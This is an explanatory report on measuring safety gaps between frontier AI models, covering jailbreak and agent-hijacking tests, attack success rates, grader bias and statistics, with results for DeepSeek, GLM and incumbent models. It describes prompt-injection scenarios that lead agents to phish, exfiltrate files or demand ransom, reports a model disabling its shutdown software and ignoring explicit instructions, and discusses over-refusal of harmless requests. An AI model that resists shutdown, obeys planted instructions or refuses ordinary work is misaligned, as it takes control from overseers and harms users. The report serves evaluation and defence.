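# Measured safety gaps between challenger and incumbent frontier AI models

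## What is a safety gap between two AI models, and how is it measured?

A safety gap between two AI models is a difference in how often they produce harmful behaviour on the same test. These models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train them on enormous amounts of text, then train them to follow instructions. During the second stage, most developers also train the model to refuse some requests, such as a request to write malware. Companies differ in how much work they put into refusals and in how well those refusals hold up under pressure. Since the start of 2025, outside testers have been comparing results across companies.

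Two government bodies do part of this testing: the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST. CAISI changed its name in 2026, and its official page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but it published its comparisons of Chinese and American models under the old name. Interest in these comparisons grew as the Chinese models became more widely used. Downloads of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

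Most comparisons are between a challenger, meaning a newer or trailing developer, and an incumbent, meaning an established one. The incumbents are OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). The challengers are mainly the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax, along with Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Both terms also refer to the companies' models.

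The line between challengers and incumbents is a working convention. xAI is a newcomer, but a very well-funded one. DeepSeek trails, though how far depends on the subject. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model scored 44% on a software-engineering benchmark that the agency had built, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on one set of competition mathematics problems the two scored 97% and 100%. Challengers can also be Western, such as Reflection AI, whose *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduced its first model. Testers often include companies that don't fit clearly into either group, such as Amazon, Meta and Alibaba.

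### From a harmful request to a percentage

A misuse test starts with a list of requests that a model should refuse. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model released in June 2026, used 30 hacking requests. CAISI gave each one a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many security tasks are as useful to defenders as to attackers, and a model that helps with an ambiguous request has not clearly failed.

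The tester then sends every request to every model, either unchanged or inside a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The plain version tests whether the model refuses the request at all, and the jailbroken version tests whether it still refuses when someone tries to get around its refusals. CAISI ran both. For the jailbroken version, it tried the same 30 publicly available jailbreaks on each model and counted only the one that worked best on that model.

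A person or, in most large tests, another language model then decides whether each response counts as harmful. CAISI's graders marked whether a response complied fully with the request. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each response contained, since a jailbroken model may answer without giving the attacker anything useful. This mattered for GLM-5.2, because the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

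The last step is to calculate the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests that got a harmful response. A lower rate is safer. With 30 requests, a single response changes the rate by more than three points. A model that would comply half the time in the long run could easily score between about 32% and 68% by chance, so chance could explain a ten-point difference between two models, but not an eighty-point difference.

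Chance differences between two attack success rates are easier to deal with than differences in how the rates were measured. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing these rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two rates must estimate the same quantity. If one tester counts an attack as successful when any of fifty tries works and another allows only one try, the rates differ even for the same model. The second is measurement validity, which means that the requests must actually be harmful and the grader must actually detect harm.

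Graders fail the validity condition in a way that is easy to miss, because a grader can be equally accurate on two models and still favour one of them. Write *a* for the true share of harmful responses. The rate that the tester measures is then, on average:

measured ASR = (share of harmful responses caught) × *a* + (share of harmless responses wrongly flagged) × (1 − *a*)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both respond harmfully half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the measured rates of harmful responses are 46% and 60%, a gap of 14 points between two equally safe models. This happens if the grader catches 76% of one model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, while for the other model the figures are 90% and 30%. Something like this happened in an earlier jailbreak study, where Anthropic's Claude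 2.1 had a particular way of responding safely that the graders often marked as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. The remedy is to check the grader against human judgement separately for each model, but few jailbreak studies do this.

A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless, which is one reason researchers have begun to question refusal as a stand-in for safety. Some developers therefore also report how often a model complies with harmless requests. Reflection AI says that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, so it fails to help with nearly one harmless request in five. Two models with the same ASR may differ considerably on this second measure, and readers who compare only ASR can mistake general reluctance for good judgement.

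### Hijacking an agent

An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as an email account, a file store or a command line, that it uses to carry out tasks for someone. Agent hijacking means planting instructions in data that the agent reads, so that it works for the attacker. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post CAISI first released in January 2025, attributes this weakness to the way current agents generally receive the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted outside data as one combined input. As a result, an agent can mistake text in a stranger's email for an instruction.

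To test for this, the tester builds a simulated workplace with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. A legitimate user gives the agent an ordinary task. The tester hides an instruction in the data the agent must read for that task, telling it to do something else, such as send the user's files to an outsider. The hijacking succeeds if the agent follows the hidden instruction, and the ASR is the share of scenarios in which this happens.

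For GLM-5.2, CAISI combined four attacker tasks with three hiding places (an email, a calendar event and a document) and tried 31 public attacks. It picked the best attack for each model on one set of scenarios and scored it on another, so that lucky results during selection would not inflate its score. It also ran an automated search for new attacks tailored to each model.

Prompt injection tests are easier to grade than misuse tests because software can usually check whether the agent sent the email or ran the program, but studies still differ on what counts as a successful attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its closing message. Attack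 success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from incumbents.

Those percentages are much smaller than CAISI's because the competition's organisers divided successful attacks by all attempts, including every participant's failed drafts, whereas CAISI keeps only the best attack for each model. The two rates are therefore not comparable, even though both are called ASR.

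An average over several hidden tasks can also mislead. In its 2025 post, CAISI reported a mean attack success rate of 57% across five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to an untrusted address to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded far more often on some tasks than on others. A model that always sends the harmless email but never carries out the ransom task is much safer than one that does the reverse, but both would have the same average.

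### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Two kinds of protection can lower an ASR. Model-level safeguards are behaviours that the developer has trained into the model, especially refusals. System-level safeguards are filters and classifiers that a provider runs around the model, for example to screen incoming requests or block dangerous answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep their strongest models on their own servers, where they can use both refusal training and filters. The Chinese challengers have mostly released open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run. The download includes whatever refusals the model learned in training, but not the developer's filters. A careful business might add its own filters, but someone who wants the model for an attack has no reason to. They can also alter the weights to remove the refusals, which is why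 CAISI calls its jailbreak results for open-weight models a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them.

In its security and misuse tests, CAISI ran the American models with their system-level safeguards on, as the public uses them. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 from downloaded weights on its own servers with no filters added, as a self-hosting user would. It warned that the developers' own hosted services might give different results. The comparison is reasonable for deciding which product to worry about, but it is a poor guide to which company trains its models better, because some unknown part of the American models' advantage may come from those safeguards.

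### Misuse, hijacking, conduct and capability

"Safety" in these tests covers three properties, distinguished by who wants the harm. In misuse, the user wants it, while in hijacking an outsider does and the user is the victim. The third property is the model's own conduct, where nobody asks for harm but the model does something its user or operator would not accept, such as getting around oversight or breaking a rule to finish a job.

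Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested how DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaves when faced with shutdown. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests in which it was warned of imminent shutdown, and in 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The tests used no jailbreak or planted instruction. Fangcun also cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

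Capability is a separate matter, and means what a model can do, whether or not it should. The Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports findings on capability, misuse and conduct from the security firm Irregular's evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. On capability, the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. On misuse, it refused none of the offensive tasks. On conduct, it kept reproducing computer code from memory in other tests after explicit instructions not to.

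At the same refusal rate, a more capable model is more dangerous because the help it gives is more useful. Low capability can also make an agent look safer than it is on a hijacking test, since an agent that tries to follow a planted instruction but fails may be counted as not hijacked. CAISI's hijacking benchmark records partial as well as full completion, which should catch some of these cases.

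The competition gives little evidence that safety rises with capability, so a challenger's gap may not close as its models improve. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's ASR with its score on a test of graduate-level science and found a correlation of −0.31, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. With so few models, a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but their ASRs were 8.5% and 4.8%. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did resist attacks better, but across families the developer's training methods seemed to matter more than capability.

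### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

In September 2025, NIST announced that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for a group of American models. There are three usual ways to state this gap.

The difference is 94 − 8 = 86 percentage points, so the weaker model complies with 86 more of every 100 malicious requests. The ratio is 94 ÷ 8, or about 12. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the odds of compliance are 94 ÷ 6 = 15.7 for the weaker model and 8 ÷ 92 = 0.087 for the stronger. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or about 180.

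All three figures are correct, but they give very different impressions. The table shows them alongside a made-up pair of rates, 12% and 1%, and the best and worst results from the hijacking competition.

| Rates compared | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% and 8% | 86 points | 11.75 | 180 |
| 12% and 1% | 11 points | 12 | 13.5 |
| 8.5% and 0.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) | 8 points | 17 | 18.5 |

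The top two rows have the same ratio, but the jailbreak in the top row almost always gets past the weaker model's refusals, while the weaker model in the second row still refuses 88 requests in 100. The bottom row has the largest ratio and the smallest difference.

Ratios also depend on what the tester counts. If the tester counts refusals instead, 94% and 8% become 6% and 92%, and the ratio becomes about 15 in the other direction. Likewise, 12% and 1% become 88% and 99%, so the stronger model refuses only 1.1 times as often. The difference and the odds ratio keep their size either way, but the odds ratio becomes unstable near 0% and 100%. If 94% and 8% are rounded figures, the true odds ratio could be anywhere from about 155 to 212, while the difference could shift by only a point either way.

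The difference is the best single number for estimating how many more harmful responses to expect. The ratio is more useful when both rates are low and the volume is high. At 10,000 attempts, for example, rates of 1% and 12% mean 100 and 1,200 successes. Both measures can mislead unless the two underlying rates are also given. In the same announcement, NIST gave its hijacking result only as a ratio: agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. That ratio could mean that the DeepSeek agents followed nearly every malicious instruction or only about one in eight.

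## What did the first jailbreak tests of DeepSeek-R1 find?

DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before answering. It came close to OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model, in mathematics and coding. Within two weeks, security companies and university groups were publishing safety comparisons. The incumbents have since replaced every model in those comparisons, so the results apply only to models from early 2025.

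### Cisco's 50 prompts

The best-known test came from the networking company Cisco, working with the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm Cisco had bought the year before. According to Cisco's blog post at the end of January, the team drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public list of 400 harmful requests in seven categories, such as cybercrime and misinformation. A program then searched for a jailbreak that would get each request past the model. The team ran the models at temperature 0, which makes answers nearly repeatable. Software detected refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. The test cost less than $50.

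The program succeeded against R1 on all 50 requests, an ASR of 100%. Cisco counted a request as a success if the program found a jailbreak for it, so the figure doesn't measure how often R1 would have refused if someone had asked directly.

Cisco charted the results of the same test for five other models, and individual news reports gave only some of them. *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) gave an attack success rate of 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gave 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gave 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The rates for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were reported less directly, as described below. The last column of the table shows the range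 of true rates consistent with each result, given that the test used 50 prompts.

| Model | Successful attacks out of 50 | ASR | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 48 | 96% | 87–99% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 43 | 86% | 74–93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 32 | 64% | 50–76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 18 | 36% | 24–50% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 13 | 26% | 16–40% |

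The incumbents differed from one another far more than the headlines suggested. Their attack success rates ranged from 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview to 86% for its GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models in the world. R1 was 74 points worse than o1-preview but only 14 points worse than GPT-4o. Dyos's article in Fortune compared R1 only with o1-preview. A reader would reasonably conclude that American models as a group resisted most jailbreaks, but two of the four incumbents did not.

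### How much 50 prompts can show

R1 complied with all 50 requests, but its true compliance rate could be below 100%. The 95% confidence interval extends down to about 93%, the rate at which 50 successes in a row would occur 2.5% of the time (the fiftieth root of 0.025). A perfect run would occur about 8% of the time at a true rate of 95%, but only about once in 200 tests at 90% (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005).

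For rates in the middle of the scale a common choice is the Wilson interval. With *n* prompts and a measured rate *p*, it runs between the two values of

(*p* + z²/2*n* ± z√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + z²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + z²/*n*), where z = 1.96.

For o1-preview, with *p* = 0.26 and *n* = 50, this comes to 0.277 ± 0.118, or roughly 16% to 40%. With four times as many prompts, the range would be about half as wide, from 20% to 32%.

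The gap between R1 and o1-preview in the table is too large for luck to plausibly explain. R1 and Llama 3.1 405B differ by only two refusals, and if the two models were equally weak, both refusals would come from the same model about half the time. R1 and GPT-4o differ by seven refusals, which is harder to attribute to luck because all seven would come from the same one of two equally weak models only about once in 80 tests. So R1 was probably weaker than GPT-4o against this attack, but the test measured the size of the difference poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview are too close to rank.

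These intervals account only for chance differences in which requests the team sampled. A different attack program could have changed every rate in the table, by different amounts for different models, and no interval computed from the 50 results would account for that.

Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", but its test can't support this because it compared finished models and didn't vary how they were trained. The results even count against the explanation, since Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o did nearly as badly and, by Cisco's own account, came from developers with much larger budgets. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek did little safety training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study, found that R1 responded harmfully to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts and calls this unsurprising for that reason.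 DeepSeek did train a reward model on 106,000 prompts to score responses as safe or unsafe, but it used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

### How 86% became 14%

In March 2025 the Tennessee AI Advisory Council recommended that the state continue to ban DeepSeek from government use. Its *DeepSeek AI Security Assessment* (2025) lists a "jailbreak success rate" of 100% for R1, 14% for GPT-4o and 36% for Gemini, and attributes the first two figures to Cisco's evaluation. The R1 figure is correct, but the other two seem to be the shares of attacks that the models blocked, since the attacks succeeded 86% of the time against GPT-4o and 64% against Gemini. The assessment cites a news site and a security company for the claim, so the error may have been made before the council received the figures.

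The evidence that the true ASRs are 86% for GPT-4o and 64% for Gemini is indirect but consistent. TechRadar printed an ASR of 86% for "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that has never existed and whose name looks like a mix of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A reader who commented under Cisco's post also gives 86% for ChatGPT, and another says that Llama and GPT-4o "don't fare much better" than R1 in the graphic. Codingmall, a weak source that gets Claude's rate wrong, gives 64% for Gemini. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reports that the models other than R1 and o1 fell between 36% and 96%, which rules out 14% for GPT-4o.

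The mistake made the gap between R1 and GPT-4o look six times as large, at 86 points instead of 14. An official reading the table would have thought that GPT-4o stopped six in seven jailbreaks, which is the share it actually let through. The council had other grounds for a ban, including weak encryption and the storage of user data in China, so the correct figure might not have changed its advice.

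### Enkrypt AI's "11 times"

The security company Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report*, also published in January 2025, found that R1 was 11 times more likely than o1 to create harmful output and four times more likely to produce insecure code. It rated R1 four times more toxic than GPT-4o and three times more biased than Claude 3 Opus. The Tennessee document repeats R1's rates from Enkrypt's test. Dividing each rate by the matching ratio gives a rough rate for the incumbent, provided both numbers come from the same set of prompts.

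| Enkrypt AI's measure | R1 | Ratio claimed | Implied rate for the incumbent | Implied difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 45% | 11 (o1) | about 4% | 41 points |
| Insecure or malicious code | 78% | 4 (o1) | about 20% | 58 points |
| Toxic output | 6.68% | 4 (GPT-4o) | about 2% | 5 points |
| Biased output | 83% | 3 (Claude 3 Opus) | about 28% | 55 points |

The "11 times" figure in the headlines is the largest ratio but only the third-largest difference. The implied 28% bias failure rate for Claude 3 Opus conflicts with the Tennessee document, which lists 5%. At 5%, R1 would be about 17 times more biased than Claude 3 Opus, rather than the three times Enkrypt reported. Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* called the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

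A Spanish university team found a similar ratio with a much larger test. Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, sent 1,260 unsafe prompts to each model and confirmed by hand 151 unsafe responses from R1 (12.0%) and 15 from o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model (1.2%). With that many prompts, chance could move R1's rate only between about 10% and 14%. The larger problem is that the test compared a smaller relative of R1 with no filter to a complete OpenAI product. The full R1 was too big for the team's hardware, so they used a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from it. OpenAI's service refused 565 of the prompts as policy violations, apparently before they reached o3-mini, and the team counted those refusals as safe. The researchers acknowledge the OpenAI half of this problem.

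### R1 against o3-mini on seven benchmarks

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, February 2025) was the broadest of the early comparisons. It tested the full R1, DeepSeek's non-reasoning model V3 and o3-mini on the same seven sets of prompts, with GPT-4o as the main grader. The researchers were from two University of California campuses and Cisco, which also funded part of the work. The paper reports four of the results as the share of safe responses, and the table inverts these so that lower is safer throughout.

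| Test (number of prompts) | R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | o3-mini | R1 minus o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies (5,694) | 48.4% | 61.2% | 29.9% | 18.5 points |
| Help with cyberattacks (377) | 92.6% | 85.4% | 19.1% | 73.5 points |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code (500) | 50.4% | 17.8% | 4.6% | 45.8 points |
| Phishing a simulated victim (200) | 100% | 100% | 5.0% | 95.0 points |
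| Jailbreaks (810) | 73.9% | 84.6% | 56.6% | 17.3 points |
| Prompt injection (251) | 40.2% | 34.3% | 15.5% | 24.7 points |

o3-mini was safer on every test, but the gap ranged from 17 to 95 points. It was smallest on jailbreaks, where o3-mini itself failed more than half the time, and largest on phishing and cyberattacks, where the testers asked for harmful help without disguising it as a jailbreak. A large part of R1's weakness in early 2025 was therefore that it seldom refused a request about hacking in the first place. Cisco's jailbreak test could not have picked this up, because it pushed every request as far as its program could.

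The seventh set of prompts consisted of 250 harmless requests that look dangerous. R1 complied fully with 96.0% of them and o3-mini with 92.8%, so o3-mini was only slightly more prone to unnecessary refusals. Zhou and colleagues also found that R1's visible reasoning was less safe than its final answers. On the jailbreak prompts, 33.2% of the answers were safe but only 18.9% of the reasoning was, because R1 sometimes set out harmful details and then declined to help. They also tested a distilled R1, which was less safe on the first four tests than the Llama model DeepSeek built it from.

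Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation that they could not see all of o3-mini's safety mechanisms, so OpenAI's filters may account for some of its lead, as in the Spanish test.

### DeepSeek's own figures

DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Fortune asked for comment in February. Its fullest answer came in September 2025, the same month the US government announced its first results. Nature published the R1 paper with a supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), whose safety report has a section on jailbreaks. DeepSeek's own edition of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports tests of R1 with and without the filter the company runs on its hosted service.

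That filter first checks each user's message against a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with a list of 11 safety standards, and V3's assessment determines whether the service withdraws the response. The standards cover the usual harms, but they also require compliance with local policies and forbid teaching people to get around network restrictions, so they define unsafe answers more broadly than an American tester would.

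DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 types of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. They asked each question on its own, then again with a jailbreak picked at random from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o sorted the responses into safe, unsafe and refused, and DeepSeek says GPT-4o agreed with human judges on more than 95% of a sample. The incumbents' results include the effect of any filters their services apply.

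| Model | Unsafe, plain question | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Refused, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
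| DeepSeek-R1, with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

On plain questions, R1 without its filter was only slightly worse than GPT-4o. Jailbreaks raised its unsafe rate by 61 percentage points, compared with 3 to 19 points for every other unfiltered or outside model in the table. With the filter on, R1 was safer than all the incumbents under jailbreaks, almost entirely because the service refused to answer. The filtered result applies to R1 as DeepSeek hosts it, and the unfiltered result applies to the downloaded model.

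DeepSeek's figures put R1 about 56 points behind GPT-4o under jailbreaks, four times the gap in Cisco's test. The most likely reason is that the attacks differed. DeepSeek added one randomly chosen, ready-made jailbreak to each question, and GPT-4o refused most of those, whereas Cisco's program kept searching for an attack that worked. R1 trailed OpenAI's reasoning models by 74 points in both tests, behind o1-preview in Cisco's and o1 in DeepSeek's.

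The safety report also includes HarmBench, the source of Cisco's prompts. R1 without its filter got a safety score of 35.0 out of 100, while the incumbents scored between 72.7 and 84.0. When the grader couldn't see its reasoning, R1 scored 58.0, so the visible reasoning accounts for a good part of the gap. DeepSeek attributes the low score to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for the lyrics of copyrighted songs. That may well explain some of it, since copyright is one of HarmBench's categories and few people would call song lyrics dangerous. Intellectual property can't explain the 85.9% in the jailbreak test, because that test used DeepSeek's own questions and intellectual property was a small part of one of its four categories.

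DeepSeek acknowledges that open models face more severe jailbreak problems than closed ones, because a model run locally has no filter around it, and it advises developers who build on open models to add one. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) highlighted DeepSeek's admission that open release "introduces potential risks of misuse". But openness explains less of R1's weakness than DeepSeek implies. DeepSeek's V3 is also open, and without a filter it complied with 36.4% of the jailbroken questions, less than half R1's rate. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 did about as well as GPT-4o, although DeepSeek doesn't say whether a filter helped it.

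The first round of tests in 2025 disagreed on whether reasoning training made R1 less safe than V3, which started from the same base model. DeepSeek's jailbreak results suggest that it did, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe. Zhou and colleagues found R1 worse than V3 at refusing cyberattack requests but 11 points better against jailbreaks. The results may differ because the jailbreaks came from different collections, and reasoning about a request before answering may help a model recognize some kinds of disguised requests but lead it to accept others.

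## How large a gap did the US government measure in DeepSeek's models?

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published what Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described as the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek's models against American frontier models. The largest safety gap was 86 percentage points, on jailbreaks. The gaps on two hijacking tasks were 48 and 33 points. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, and found a gap of about ten points in Chinese and two or three in English.

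CAISI did the evaluation because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. Its tasks also include assessing the adoption of foreign AI, security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence", so the report covers performance, cost, adoption, security and political content.

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The DeepSeek models were R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1, from August. The American models were OpenAI's flagship GPT-5, its smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, its open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

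CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines instead of using DeepSeek's service. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, describes all the models as running this way, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4, so CAISI must have used those three as hosted services.

The table gives the main safety results. The jailbreak rates come from NIST's announcement, the phishing rates from Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, and the rest from Ticong. Ticong identifies the model in the two-factor test only as R1, which could mean either version.

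| What CAISI counted | DeepSeek | American models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% | 86 points |
| Hijacked agent sends phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading model) | 48 points |
| Hijacked agent tries to steal two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% | 33 points |
| CCP talking points repeated, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% | 9–10 points |
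| CCP talking points repeated, in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% | 2–3 points |

### The rates behind "12 times more likely"

CAISI had described its approach to hijacking tests in the January 2025 post that reported the 57% average. CAISI started from AgentDojo, a public test framework that researchers at ETH Zurich built. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging and a bank, and gives the agent tools to use in each.

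AgentDojo's attacker tasks left out some serious risks, so CAISI added three kinds of task. In these, the attacker tries to make the agent download and run an untrusted program on a stand-in for the user's computer, send large amounts of the user's data to a stranger, or send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is due to meet. The DeepSeek evaluation used very similar attacker tasks. NIST reported that hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials in a simulated environment.

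The headline figure of 12 compares how often R1-0528 followed malicious instructions with how often GPT-5 and Opus 4 did. If it is one average rate divided by another, the American average was at most about 8%, because R1-0528's rate can't exceed 100%. The 4% rate for stealing two-factor codes suggests that the American average may have been lower. At an American average of 4%, R1-0528 would have followed the instructions 48% of the time, and at 2%, 24% of the time. Either rate would be a serious problem for a business that lets an agent read outside email.

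A ratio with such a small denominator is also unstable. On the two-factor task, 37% against 4% is a ratio of about 9. If the American rate had been 3%, the ratio would have been about 12, even though the gap would have grown by only one point. The task-level rates are therefore a better guide to the size of the gap than the headline ratio.

NIST used R1-0528 for the comparison, which favored DeepSeek because R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. V3.1 came out three months later and was less secure, so DeepSeek's resistance to hijacking did not improve with every release.

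The low rates for American models also call for some caution. In January, CAISI had tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, but after CAISI and UK AISI staff developed new attacks specifically for that model, the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The 4% rate for GPT-5 and Opus 4 therefore applies only to the attacks tested, and an attacker who spent time on either model might do much better.

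Repeated attempts also change the ratio between the success rates. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed 64% of the time (1 − 0.96²⁵ ≈ 0.64). At 37% per attempt, at least one success would be practically certain. The ratio would fall from about 9 to about 1.6, while the difference would stay near 36 points. This calculation probably overstates the effect of repeated attempts. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of its five January tasks, the average success rate rose only from 57% to 80%, probably because some tasks remain difficult however often the attacker tries.

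### Malicious requests under a common jailbreak

The jailbreak test used openly malicious requests about harmful biology, hacking and other cybercrime. According to an article in Just Security, CAISI's testing included requests for help with hijacking webcams and running romance-investment frauds, and one DeepSeek model complied with every hacking and scam request.

Ticong gives ranges instead of averages, with DeepSeek's models complying in 95% to 100% of tests and the American models in 5% to 12%. NIST's 94% for R1-0528 is just below the first range, so the range may cover only the other two DeepSeek models, or Ticong may have rounded. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the 94% figure also shows that DeepSeek's May update improved on the original R1 by at most six points in this test.

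NIST's announcement doesn't give the number of requests, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap. Even if CAISI had used only 30 requests, as it did for GLM-5.2 in 2026, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 80% to 98% for R1-0528 and from about 2% to 23% for the American models. Grader error is also unlikely to explain the gap, which is six times the 14-point false gap in Chouldechova and colleagues' example.

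The announcement also leaves out the compliance rates without a jailbreak, so the 94% rate could mean either that the jailbreak defeated refusals that normally worked or that R1-0528 rarely refused anyway. Earlier tests of the original R1 support both explanations, depending on the subject. In DeepSeek's own test, which covered many kinds of harm, jailbreaks raised unfiltered R1's unsafe rate by 61 percentage points. But when Zhou and colleagues asked for help with cyberattacks, R1 nearly always complied without a jailbreak. The jailbreak may therefore have made little difference to R1-0528's compliance with hacking requests.

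CAISI used a well-known jailbreak technique that developers have had time to train against, so the 8% measures how well the American models resist an attack their developers had probably seen. Cisco's automated search for jailbreaks was a harder test, and two of the four incumbents failed it most of the time. CAISI's result shows that American models stopped most users who had a ready-made jailbreak and that DeepSeek's models stopped almost none. It is much weaker evidence about users who are prepared to develop their own.

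### Counting party narratives

CAISI's political test used 190 open-ended questions, in English and Chinese, about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review and the security news site iHLS. In December 2025, on its page about Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI defined the score as the average percentage of CCP talking points that the model aligns with when asked a question. For example, an answer that repeated one of a question's five talking points would score 20%.

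V3.1 could have scored 12% in Chinese because a few answers repeated every talking point or because many answers repeated one or two. The score doesn't mean that 12% of its answers were propaganda, although Ticong's wording implies this.

NIST's claim that DeepSeek's models echoed "four times as many" misleading narratives fits the Chinese results better than the English ones. Compared with the American models' 2–3%, V3.1's rate was 4 to 6 times as high in Chinese but only 1.7 to 2.5 times as high in English. NIST's figure covers DeepSeek's models as a group, so the other two may have changed the average, but someone using V3.1 in English would see a much smaller difference than that figure suggests. Daily Security Review and iHLS correctly stress that the censorship appears in both languages, but V3.1's rate was more than twice as high in Chinese.

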